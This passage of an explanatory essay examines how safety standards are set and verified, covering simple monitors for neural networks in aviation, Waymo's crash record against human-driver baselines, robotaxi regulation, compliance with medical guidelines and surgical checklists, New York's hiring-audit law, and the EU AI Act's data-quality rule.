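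A simpler program could monitor the network, for example by comparing its result with satellite navigation and alerting the pilots if the two disagree. Rushby argues that if the monitor is simple enough for engineers to have a good chance of making it flawless, they can calculate how much it improves reliability. If the network makes a dangerous error in one of every 10,000 approaches, and the chance that the monitor is flawed is at most one in 10,000, the chance of an undetected error is at most one in 100 million per approach. This works for finding a runway because another instrument can check the answer. If only a neural network can do a task, a monitor simple enough to verify may be unable to detect the network's errors.

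## Self-driving cars: safe compared with whom?

Driverless taxis already rely on the kind of neural networks that aviation rules struggle to accommodate. Cars run by Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Regulators can compare these cars with human drivers, a standard that real systems can meet because people often drive badly. They still have to decide which human drivers to use for the comparison.

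### Five criteria and one crash record

The strictest standard would allow no crashes at all. One night in June 2026, a Waymo car was waiting at a red light in Scottsdale, Arizona, when an SUV speeding from behind swerved across two lanes and hit it. The SUV's driver went to hospital with serious injuries, according to the federal crash report reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. This crash would count against Waymo under a zero-crash standard. The standard could instead cover only avoidable crashes, but somebody would have to decide which crashes were avoidable.

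A regulator could instead require the car to be safer than the average driver, or at least as safe as a good one. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 takes the second approach, with a standard based on "careful and competent human drivers". British law already uses almost the same phrase to define careless driving. This standard is higher than the average, which includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones.

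The fifth option is a documented safety case. Under UL 4600, which the American standards organisation Underwriters Laboratories first published in 2020, developers write one for their vehicle and have independent assessors check it. The standard lists many hazards that the safety case should address, but sets no maximum crash rate.

The same record can pass one of these tests and fail another. In *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) examined about 50 million miles that Waymo cars drove without a human driver between 2021 and 2024. They counted 64 crashes serious enough that a reasonable person would or might have reported them to the police.

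| Criterion | Do the 64 crashes satisfy it? |
|---|---|
| No crashes | No |
| No avoidable crashes | Almost certainly not: the Waymo car was the main contributor to five crashes and possibly to five more |
| Safer than the average driver | Yes: 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers |
| As safe as a careful and competent driver | Unknown: nobody records how many miles such drivers cover |
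| A sound safety case | Crash counts alone cannot settle this |

The missing mileage can affect whether a robotaxi counts as safe enough. Suppose that impaired and reckless people drive 10% of the miles but have half the crashes. The other drivers would then have about 2.3 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for all drivers. A robotaxi with three crashes per million miles would be safer than the average driver but fail the British test. Waymo's rate of 1.28 would meet both standards.

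Waymo tests how well its software avoids collisions by comparing it with a simulated driver who is sober and always watching the hazard. In another simulation, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. Waymo ran these simulations itself, and the results hold only if the reconstructions are accurate.

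It is technically possible for a self-driving system to be safer than the average driver, but not every system is. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a test track at the University of Michigan. It showed only 6 of the 14 driving skills they looked for and crashed about three times per thousand miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average driver.

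### Where 275 million miles comes from

Before any company had a large driverless fleet, Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, calculated how far one would have to drive to show that it was safe. Americans were then dying on the roads at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule, the distance a fleet must drive without a death to match that rate is

n = 3 / (1.09 per 100 million) ≈ 275 million miles.

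To show that they were no worse than human drivers, self-driving cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to do that. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. To measure their death rate to within 20%, the cars would have to drive until they had been involved in about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles. Injuries are much more common, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars' injury rate was no higher than that of human drivers.

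Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not demonstrate safety before release. Aviation has a more severe version of this problem, because its one-in-a-billion limit is too low to verify by testing, and the partial solution is similar. A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* objected that their RAND calculation considers only a car's mileage, although nobody would put a car on the road without other reasons to trust it.

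Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 90% chance that a self-driving car's death rate is a tenth of the human rate and a 10% chance that it is three times the human rate. After 100 million miles without a death, the engineer should be 99.5% confident in the lower rate. Someone who started out only 10% confident in the lower rate should now be about 72% confident. A safety case can provide the initial confidence, but the conclusion then depends on how good the safety case is.

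### Should regulators wait for a better car?

Waiting for safer cars also leads to deaths. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND compared allowing automated cars once they were 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. They ran 500 scenarios with different assumptions about when the cars would arrive, how fast people would adopt them and how fast they would improve, according to RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*. Allowing the cars at 10% saved more lives in the short term in nearly every scenario, and in the long term in all of them. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* reported a difference of thousands of lives over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30.

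Most of that benefit comes late, when the cars are safer and more widely used. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* quotes a figure of about 35,200 deaths on American roads in 2015. If self-driving cars were 10% safer than human drivers and drove 5% of all miles, they would prevent about 175 of those deaths a year. If they were 75% safer and drove half of all miles, they would prevent about 13,000. Reaching that second stage five years sooner would save some 65,000 lives, so the argument for early deployment depends heavily on whether it would speed up that progress.

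There is little evidence for this, and companies can also improve their software with simulations and by driving with a human supervisor in the car. Waymo's crash rate fell by a third between 2023 and 2024 in the IIHS data, but the 2023 figure is based on only 16 crashes, so the drop could be chance. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers. They compare this with 64% and 55% in earlier studies and conclude that Waymo has stayed as safe while expanding into new areas. Waymo also never tried the policy that RAND modelled. Its cars were already much safer than the average driver when it began to expand quickly.

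Early deployment could even delay adoption if it destroys public trust. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and in 2023 a car operated by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Both programmes later ended. If crashes by cars only slightly safer than human drivers set the whole industry back ten years, about 130,000 lives would be lost by the same arithmetic.

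Phil Koopman, the engineer who led the drafting of UL 4600, expects people to compare robotaxis with human drivers incident by incident, whatever the overall statistics show. He thinks a robotaxi that does something a sensible driver would never do, such as endangering schoolchildren, will look unacceptable even if it crashes less often. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had been illegally passing stopped school buses, a fault that crash statistics would not reveal until a car hit a child. In *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, published by the association of state highway safety offices (GHSA), the group's chief executive complained that people had expected automated cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the death toll from human driving.

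An average can also hide a higher risk to one group. Suppose a city's human drivers kill 100 car occupants and 10 cyclists a year, and automated cars would kill 50 occupants and 20 cyclists. Total deaths would fall from 110 to 70, but deaths would double among cyclists, who get no benefit from robotaxis they aren't riding in. A comparative standard can prevent this by requiring automated cars to be at least as safe as human drivers for each group. Waymo's figures suggest its cars would meet this requirement for injuries. Compared with average drivers, it reports 93% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians, 86% fewer that injure cyclists and 82% fewer that injure motorcyclists.

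### Waymo's record in 2026

The table combines Waymo's figures up to June 2026 with the IIHS figures up to 2024. All of them exclude freeways and count crashes regardless of fault.

| Source and outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo: death or serious injury | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Waymo: airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |
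| Waymo: any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| IIHS: reportable to police | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% | 60–75% |
| IIHS: nonfatal injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% | 68–89% |

The intervals for Waymo's own figures come from its counts of about 3, 80 and 183 crashes, with the human rates taken as exact. They cover only chance variation in those counts. Errors in the human baseline could matter more, because people do not report every crash, while robotaxi companies must report even minor ones.

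The two sources correct for unreported human crashes differently. For crashes with any injury, Waymo raises the human rate on the assumption that people fail to report 32% of them. Teoh and colleagues adjusted the self-driving rate instead. They read hundreds of crash descriptions and left out about 78% of the incidents as too minor for a reasonable person to report. This involves a lot of judgement, and many of the descriptions were vague or partly redacted.

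The choice of area makes an even bigger difference. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human baseline of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS figure is 1.27. Unreported crashes explain only a small part of the gap. Much of the rest is probably due to geography, since the IIHS baseline covers the whole urban area and Waymo gives more weight to the busy streets where its cars drive most. But Waymo's own rate in the city, 0.67, is about half of even the lower IIHS baseline. The evidence that Waymo has fewer injury crashes than human drivers is therefore strong, though the exact reduction is less certain.

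Empty cars account for some of the difference. Nobody was inside 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS sample, and a crash with fewer people in it injures fewer people. Empty cars cannot explain the similar fall in airbag deployments, because Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) cites state data showing that Waymo's cars now drive nearly half of their California miles without a passenger. If robotaxis add to traffic by driving empty, a lower crash rate per mile will prevent fewer crashes than it seems to.

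Other critics object to the comparison itself. Streetsblog USA (2026) called the human driver far too low a bar. Zipper (2026) argued in *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* that cities have many better ways to prevent road deaths, even if robotaxis prove safer. A report from Hunter College and the campaign group Open Plans compared Waymo with New York's professional ride-hail drivers. It agreed that Waymo had fewer injury crashes overall, but estimated that Waymo's rate of crashes causing death or serious injury was 1.5 times that of the ride-hail drivers. Changing Lanes, a transport newsletter, replied that a single incident accounted for a third of the statistical case. If the ratio is based on three crashes, its 95% interval runs from about 0.3 to 4.4, so Waymo could be much safer than those drivers or much more dangerous.

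### Deaths, and what else remains open

Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough to compare deaths. Its total is very close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but that figure assumes no deaths. In January 2025 a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and one person died. Nobody would blame the Waymo, but a comparison that ignores fault has to include the crash.

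The national death rate is also the wrong reference for city streets. In the IIHS data, human drivers on comparable roads were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, average drivers would have had about one fatal crash in the 50 million miles of the IIHS study, with a one-in-three chance of having none, so Waymo's record of no fatal crashes over those years is weak evidence that it is safer. Over 271 million miles, average drivers would have had about six. If Waymo had one over that distance, the upper bound on its rate would be 1.7 per 100 million miles, below the human rate. A second crash would raise the bound to 2.3, slightly above the human rate, so the conclusion that Waymo is safer is not yet secure.

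The serious-injury result is firmer, though it is also based on very few crashes. Waymo uses police reports to classify these injuries and marks a case as unknown if it cannot get the report in time. Several missing cases would widen the interval, but it would take dozens more to raise Waymo's rate to the human rate.

Waymo has driven too little on freeways to provide enough data, and there is no data on appreciable snow because its cities in the comparison do not get it. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said in its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the results showed the cars to be safer "on a limited scale". The results also cannot show whether any other company's cars are safe.

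### How regulators write the rule

The UN's first regulation on automated driving, Regulation 157 of 2020, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. Such a system must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. When another car cuts in, a collision counts as preventable if a competent and careful driver could have avoided it. The regulation defines this driver as one who takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then brakes at up to 0.774 times the acceleration of gravity.

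Suppose the automated car is travelling at 60 km/h and another car cuts in at 40 km/h. The model driver needs a gap of about 10 metres to avoid a collision. If the other car cuts in 15 metres ahead, the system must avoid a collision. At 5 metres, the model driver would crash too, so the system is allowed to crash. An inspector can check whether a system meets this criterion for this manoeuvre on a test track, but a city street presents far more situations than anyone could reduce to a formula.

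In January 2026 a UN working party approved the text of a broader regulation for automated driving systems and sent it to its parent forum for adoption. The text keeps the competent and careful driver as a reference, but relies mainly on a safety case, tests, audits of the manufacturer's safety management, and monitoring after the cars go on sale.

Britain's Act requires ministers to write safety principles designed to ensure that automated vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent drivers, and that roads become safer overall than they would have been without these vehicles. The second requirement would matter if robotaxis added a great deal of traffic. In 2025 the government asked for evidence on the principles, including how to interpret "careful and competent" driver. It plans to have the whole Act in force in the second half of 2027, but created a permit scheme so that small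 driverless taxi and bus services could start as early as spring 2026.

The United States has no federal rule on how well an automated car must drive. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal standards, which cover equipment such as brakes and lights. The road safety agency NHTSA can demand a recall if it finds a dangerous defect. In 2025 the government began to rewrite standards that assume a human driver, including those on windscreen wipers and gear selectors. The SELF DRIVE Act, a proposal in the House of Representatives in early 2026, would require developers to prepare a safety case.

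Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. In June 2025 it raised the damage threshold closer to the one for human drivers, which should make comparisons easier. But no national rule requires companies to report how far their cars drive. Waymo publishes its mileage, but its competitors publish little or none, so researchers can't calculate meaningful crash rates for those competitors, as Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) points out. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the types of crashes automated vehicles have with those of human drivers. This method needs no mileage data, so it covers every company that files crash reports, but it can't show whether a company's cars crash more often than people do. Teoh and colleagues recommend requiring every company to report its mileage by month and location.

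## What people do with rules they cannot or need not follow: hospitals and a New York hiring law

Rules about how people do their jobs can be even harder to check than a robotaxi company's crash rate, because the official record of what people did may be wrong. It is also often unclear why people ignore a rule. They may be unable to follow it, nobody may be checking, breaking it may have few consequences for them, or they may doubt that it does any good. Research on American family doctors, surgical teams and New York employers provides some evidence about each of these reasons.

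### Guidelines that need a 27-hour day

Professional guidelines specify which tests, vaccines, advice and follow-up visits American primary care doctors should provide to each patient. In *Revisiting the Time Needed to Provide Adult Primary Care*, Porter, Boyd and colleagues (2022) calculated that one doctor would need 26.7 hours per working day to provide all of this care to a typical list of 2,500 adults.

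The researchers built 1,000 imaginary patient lists by drawing at random from 5,856 adults in a national health survey, weighted to represent the population. For each patient, they added up the time for every preventive service that two national expert panels recommended in 2020 for someone of that age, sex and health. They then added visits for the ten most common chronic diseases, at ten minutes per disease per visit. For acute illness, they used national averages of 0.637 visits per patient per year and 21 minutes per visit. Acute care for 2,500 patients therefore takes about 557 hours a year, or 2.2 hours a day over 250 working days.

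| Hours per working day | Doctor alone | Doctor with a full team |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | 14.1 | 2.0 |
| Chronic disease | 7.2 | 3.6 |
| Acute illness | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| Records and messages | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| Total | 26.7 | 9.3 |

More than ten of the 14.1 hours of preventive care are counselling. Weight-loss counselling takes 4.1 hours, because it has been effective only in programmes of 12 or more sessions a year. Most other services take very little of the doctor's time, such as arranging breast cancer screening, which takes about a minute a day. A doctor could therefore follow almost any one guideline, but not all of them. Porter and colleagues warn that the gap between guidelines and practice will persist if guideline writers ignore what else a doctor could do with the time.

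The total is uncertain, especially for chronic disease, because little evidence was available on how long visits take. But even if each disease took five minutes instead of ten, the doctor would still need about 23 hours a day. A doctor with only 1,500 patients would need 16. The work fitted easily into a normal day, at 4.5 hours, only when the calculation combined a short patient list, a full team and the most favourable assumptions about visits and delegation.

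A doctor working alone can't meet the guidelines, and many practices can't afford a full team, which includes dietitians, counsellors and nurses. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, pays for a dietitian's advice only if the patient has diabetes, kidney disease or a kidney transplant, although the guidelines recommend it for many other people.

Doctors evidently do much less than the guidelines recommend. *Family Physicians as Team Leaders* compared an earlier estimate that recommended care would take 21.7 hours a day with the eight hours that family doctors spent on patient care. They gave 1.3 hours to prevention, about 18% of the 7.4 hours required, and 3.0 hours to chronic disease, about 28% of the 10.6 required. Acute illness took the remaining 3.7 hours. Unlike patients in pain, healthy patients who have missed a screening test usually don't ask for help.

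According to *Assessment of Physician Priorities in Delivery of Preventive Care*, only 8% of American adults get every preventive service recommended for them. This is partly because patients decline services, but doctors also have to choose which services to offer, and they often rely on personal impressions of each one's value that may not match the evidence. Pollak, Krause and colleagues (2008) found in *Estimated time spent on preventive services by primary care physicians* that the PSA test for prostate cancer was among the services that took relatively more of doctors' time in 2001–04. In 2002, the main expert panel on prevention found too little evidence to recommend for or against that test.

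Porter and colleagues infer that many doctors skip services, shorten them or work overtime, but they did not observe any doctors. Lack of time is unlikely to be the only reason doctors skip recommended services, since they rarely face a penalty for it. But even the most conscientious doctor, working alone with an average number of patients, could not do everything the guidelines recommend.

### A checklist that takes a few minutes

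The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist, published in 2008, requires far less of people. It has 19 items, which the surgical team goes through aloud at three points. Before the anaesthetic, the team confirms who the patient is and what operation is planned. Before the first cut, everyone introduces themselves and checks, among other things, that the patient has had any necessary antibiotics. Before the patient leaves the room, a nurse confirms that no sponges or instruments are missing. In a well-equipped hospital, this takes almost no extra effort.

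*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes and colleagues, 2009) tested the checklist in eight hospitals in eight countries, with about 3,700 patients before it was introduced and 4,000 after. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%. *Surgical checklists* reports reductions of 47% in deaths and 36% in complications. The trial had no comparison hospitals, so something else may have contributed, such as staff knowing that researchers were watching. Compliance was far from complete. The researchers tracked six basic safety measures, and teams carried out all six for 34% of patients before the checklist and 57% after.

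Health authorities acted without waiting for more evidence. Britain's patient safety agency told every hospital in England and Wales to adopt the checklist by February 2010, according to *WHO Surgical Checklist and Its Practical Application in Plastic Surgery*. Ontario, Canada, made hospitals publish how often they used it, and the hospitals reported using it in more than 90% of operations.

*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before 101 hospitals adopted the checklist with the three months after. It covered 109,341 patients before and 106,360 after, making it by far the largest of the 13 studies in a review, *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*. Deaths fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, but the difference could have been chance, since the 95% interval for the odds of death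 ran from 20% lower to 3% higher. Complications barely changed. The checklist may have prevented a worthwhile number of deaths in Ontario, but it did not come close to halving the death rate.

Lucian Leape, a leading researcher on patient safety, replied in an editorial that Ontario's hospitals had probably not actually used the checklist. Supporters also pointed out that three months is a short time to change how teams work, and that the province had not required hospitals to train the teams.

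Researchers who watched operations elsewhere found the same tick-box compliance. Levy and colleagues (2012), in *Implementing a surgical checklist*, observed 142 operations at an American children's hospital whose records showed 100% compliance. No team carried out every item due before the first cut. Pickering and colleagues (2013), in *Compliance and use of the World Health Organization checklist in UK operating theatres*, watched 294 operations at five hospitals. Staff attempted the check before the first cut in 87% of operations, but left out some of the required information in almost half of those. They attempted the check at the end in only 9% of all operations.

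Difficulty is unlikely to explain the gap between 87% and 9%, because the same teams did both checks and neither takes long. Before the first cut, everyone is in the room and waiting to start. At the end, the surgeon may be leaving, the anaesthetist is waking the patient and the nurses are preparing for the next case. Even a simple check is easy to skip when it interrupts other work.

These observations make Leape's explanation plausible but do not prove it for Ontario, where Urbach's team had no observers in the operating rooms. Alternatively, good hospitals may already have done most of what is on the checklist and so had less to gain. Even before the checklist, Ontario's patients were only about half as likely to die as those in the first trial. Supporters could blame any disappointing result on poor implementation, so testing the claim that checklists work when teams use them properly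 requires studies that measure use independently of the hospital's own records.

Later results are mixed but mostly favourable. In the study with the strongest design, *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen and colleagues, 2015), surgical departments at two Norwegian hospitals adopted the checklist in random order. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, which could have been chance. A review of 25 studies, *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, includes several with no significant change in deaths, among them an American study of 6,935 operations in which the death rate went from 0.9% to 1.0%. That study also found that infections after bowel surgery halved, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the study compared infections in seven specialties, which made a chance finding more likely.

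*Adherence to the cardiac surgery checklist decreased mortality at a teaching hospital* reports a 62% reduction in deaths in a Brazilian hospital and cites a 23% fall in Australia. It also cites an Italian study that found a 27% fall within 90 days of surgery but no difference at 30 days. *Compliance with the World Health Organization’s surgical safety checklist*, a survey of Ethiopian health facilities, also linked use of the checklist to fewer deaths. Comparisons between users and non-users tend to overstate the checklist's benefit, because well-run hospitals are more likely to use it and teams may skip it in emergencies, when patients are more likely to die. The checklist probably prevents complications where teams use it, but its effect on deaths in good hospitals seems much smaller than the first trial suggested.

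### A hiring law that lets employers decide whether it applies

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers software that scores or ranks job applicants. An employer that uses such a tool has to commission an independent audit for racial and gender bias every year, publish a summary and notify applicants. The auditor calculates impact ratios. If a tool selects 50% of men and 35% of women for interviews, the impact ratio for women is 35/50, or 0.7. Federal regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a rough sign of discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer can use a very biased tool and still comply with Local Law 144 as long as it publishes the figures, although other discrimination laws still apply.

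The law is therefore easy to satisfy, at least for an employer willing to pay for an audit. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) tested whether employers complied. In the autumn of 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites and job advertisements of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They and the researchers found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants. Only 11 employers had published both. In searches that found no audit, the students clicked through 19 pages on average, so an ordinary applicant would be unlikely to find an audit even if the employer had posted one.

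The other 373 employers were not necessarily breaking the law. Some may not have used automated tools at all. Others may have been waiting for an auditor, posted the audit somewhere obscure, or notified applicants by email. Some may also have decided that the law did not cover their tools. City rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those of people. Whether an employer needs an audit can therefore depend on how it weighs the tool's score, which outsiders cannot see. An employer that gives the score 40% of the weight, an interview 35% and a written test 25% needs an audit, but one that uses the same software and weighs all three equally does not.

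Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", because investigators can count the employers that comply but not those that violate the law. Eighteen audits would mean 90% compliance if 20 of the 391 employers had tools that the law covers, but 9% if 200 did. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said that it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York to comply. If others did the same, some of the missing audits reflect a change in behaviour that lawmakers may have welcomed.

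The auditors themselves provide better evidence of deliberate violations. In interviews for a companion study by Groves and colleagues (2024), several said that clients had paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to publish the audit. Auditors also said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, had impact ratios below 0.8, yet only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were that low. Employers with bad results most likely kept them private, though errors in the audits could also have contributed to the difference. One employer removed an audit that had shown ratios below 0.8 for two groups, but it may have done so because it stopped using the tool.

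Withholding a bad audit can be cheaper for an employer than publishing evidence against itself, because the expected penalty is small. The maximum penalty is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. If an employer thinks it has a 1% chance of paying that maximum, its expected cost is $5,475. Suppose that publishing the audit would add five percentage points to its chance of a discrimination case costing $365,000, the amount one company paid in 2023 to settle federal claims that its software rejected older applicants. The expected cost of publishing is then $18,250.

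The city did little to raise the chance of a penalty. Enforcement relied on complaints, but applicants rarely know how an employer uses its software, and Wright and colleagues knew of no complaints when they published their study. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called enforcement of the law "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same audits. They also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's information line, and 75% never reached the department.

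Some of the 17 may turn out not to be violations, but the difference is large enough to suggest that the city's review was superficial. City staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations and agreed to interview companies and ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. By November 2026, the department had a new commissioner, a bigger budget and more staff. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) advised companies to list their automated hiring tools before the department contacted them.

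Better reviews of published audits would still miss employers that publish nothing. Wright and colleagues suggest applying the law to every tool that produces a score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result, and collecting all audits in one public database. Those changes would make a missing audit much easier to interpret.

### Telling the causes apart

People also ignore rules they can follow, so making a rule easier removes only one reason for ignoring it. Surgical teams skip a check that takes a minute or two, and some employers withhold an audit they have already paid for. Similarly, AI companies have sometimes missed their own deadlines for publishing safety documents.

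Looking at the people who try hardest can show whether people fail to follow a rule because it is too hard. If even those who try hardest fail, as a solo doctor with 2,500 patients must, closer supervision won't help and might do harm, because doctors could take time from more useful work to complete whatever their supervisors count. If some people comply without much trouble while others in the same position don't, the cause is more likely to be monitoring, consequences or belief.

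Monitoring can have a very large effect, depending on what the monitors look at and whether anyone hears the result. Armellino and colleagues (2012), in *Using High-Technology to Enforce Low-Technology Safety Measures*, used cameras to check whether staff in an American intensive care unit cleaned their hands when entering and leaving patients' rooms. For the first 16 weeks, remote auditors watched the video but gave the staff no feedback, and staff cleaned their hands less than 10% of the time. Over the next 16 weeks, the unit displayed the results almost immediately, and the rate rose to 82% even though cleaning hands had not become any easier. Ontario also published compliance rates, but hospitals reported their own figures, which gave them a reason to improve the paperwork whether or not they changed how they operated.

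The effect of penalties is harder to isolate because the researchers in New York could not compare employers facing different ones. The auditors' accounts suggest that employers weigh the cost of obeying against the cost of getting caught. A higher fine might have little effect as long as the chance of paying it stays close to zero. Protecting employers from lawsuits based on their published audits could encourage more of them to comply, but it would also weaken the pressure to replace a biased tool.

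The evidence on belief in a rule's purpose is the weakest. In the first checklist trial, complications fell most where staff attitudes to teamwork and safety improved most, but the trial covered only eight hospitals, and better results may have improved attitudes. In South Carolina, 14 hospitals volunteered for and completed a programme that helped them adapt the checklist and train their teams. *Mortality Trends After a Voluntary Checklist-based Surgical Safety Collaborative* (Haynes et al., 2017) found that deaths after surgery fell from 3.4% to 2.8% in these hospitals and rose from 3.5% to 3.7% in the rest of the state's hospitals. Training may explain some of the difference, and hospitals that finish such a programme may be better managed to begin with. Still, when Ontario made the checklist mandatory, reported compliance was nearly universal but deaths did not clearly fall, so persuading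 and training staff may matter more than ordering them to use a checklist.

The causes can also be hard to distinguish. A doctor with 27 hours of recommended work and eight hours to do it in must skip some of it, and a supervisor looking at the records cannot easily tell whether the doctor chose sensibly or was careless.

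## Two laws that first asked for error-free AI: the European Union and China

No developer could have complied with the first drafts of two AI laws. In 2021 the European Commission proposed that the data used to develop high-risk AI systems be free of errors. In 2023 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), proposed that everything a chatbot produced be true. The final rules only required companies to try to meet these standards. China later added numerical tests for some of its requirements, while the EU postponed the date its rule takes effect.

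### "Free of errors and complete"

Apart from its bans, the EU's AI Act sets its strictest rules for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, assesses borrowers or works inside a medical device. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021) required the data for training and testing these systems to be relevant, representative, "free of errors and complete".

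Suppose a company trains software to detect pneumonia using 100,000 chest X-rays, and the doctors who label them make one mistake in 1,000, so about 100 labels are wrong. If each later round of checking catches nine mistakes in ten, about ten will remain after the second round and about one after the third. Even then the company could not easily show that the data were clean, because by the 3/n rule finding no mistakes in a sample is evidence only that the error rate is low, not that it is zero. Real data can be much worse. Curtis Northcutt and colleagues estimated in 2021 that about 6% of the labels were wrong in the validation set of ImageNet, a photo collection that researchers had long used to compare image-recognition programs. Experienced radiologists also disagree about some X-rays, so those have no agreed label.

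Completeness is no easier to achieve. If a lung disease affects one patient in 100,000, data from 100,000 patients has a more than one-in-three chance of containing no cases. Adding patients would make that disease more likely to appear, but the data could still miss rarer ones.

The Council, which represents the member states' governments, inserted "to the best extent possible" in December 2022. The European Parliament instead wanted developers to vet the data for errors and make it as complete as possible. The final text, which the European Commission's *Article 10* reproduces, requires data to be "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for the system's intended purpose. It must also be "sufficiently representative", where the proposal had said "representative". According to *Recital 67*, one of the Act's explanatory notes, these requirements also apply to the labels.

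An auditor can check a good deal under this wording. Article 10 also requires developers to examine their data for harmful biases, take measures against them, and identify gaps in the data and how to fill them. This work should leave records. The auditor could also have specialists relabel 1,000 of the X-rays. If they found ten mistakes, the error rate would be about 1%.

But the Act does not specify whether 1% is good enough. Suppose another round of checking would halve the errors and cost €300,000. A strict reading would require that round because it is possible, and then perhaps another. A British regulator applying ALARP would weigh the cost against the risk, but "to the best extent possible" does not mention cost. The Act does require developers to take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art, so an auditor would probably compare the company with its competitors. Somebody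 would first have to write down what good competitors do. Developers assess most stand-alone high-risk systems themselves, so at first the company's own staff would decide when to stop checking.

### Standards that came too late

Harmonised standards were supposed to settle such questions. The EU has long regulated products by stating requirements in general terms in law and leaving the technical details to the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. A standard on data, for example, could specify how many labels to recheck and how to report the mistakes. Once the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a product following it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A developer may use another method, but then has to show that it meets the law.

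The Commission requested the AI standards in 2023 and wanted them by the end of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC work by consensus among experts from industry, government and elsewhere, which usually takes years. Lawmakers also did not settle the text of the Act until 2024. The experts could not adopt existing international standards as they were, because those mostly dealt with risks to an organisation's own goals, while the Act covers risks to people's health, safety and rights.

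White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that many of the standards, guidelines and assessment procedures were still in development in the summer of 2026. The Commission's guidelines on which systems counted as high-risk were still a draft when lawmakers agreed to postpone the rules, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

The Commission had proposed the postponement in November 2025 as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. It wanted the high-risk duties to start a set time after it confirmed that the necessary standards and guidance were available, or by a final date if they were not. Parliament and the Council kept only the fixed dates.

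| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as software for hiring or credit decisions | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the original deadlines. It did not change the separate duties for general-purpose models, which have their own code of practice.

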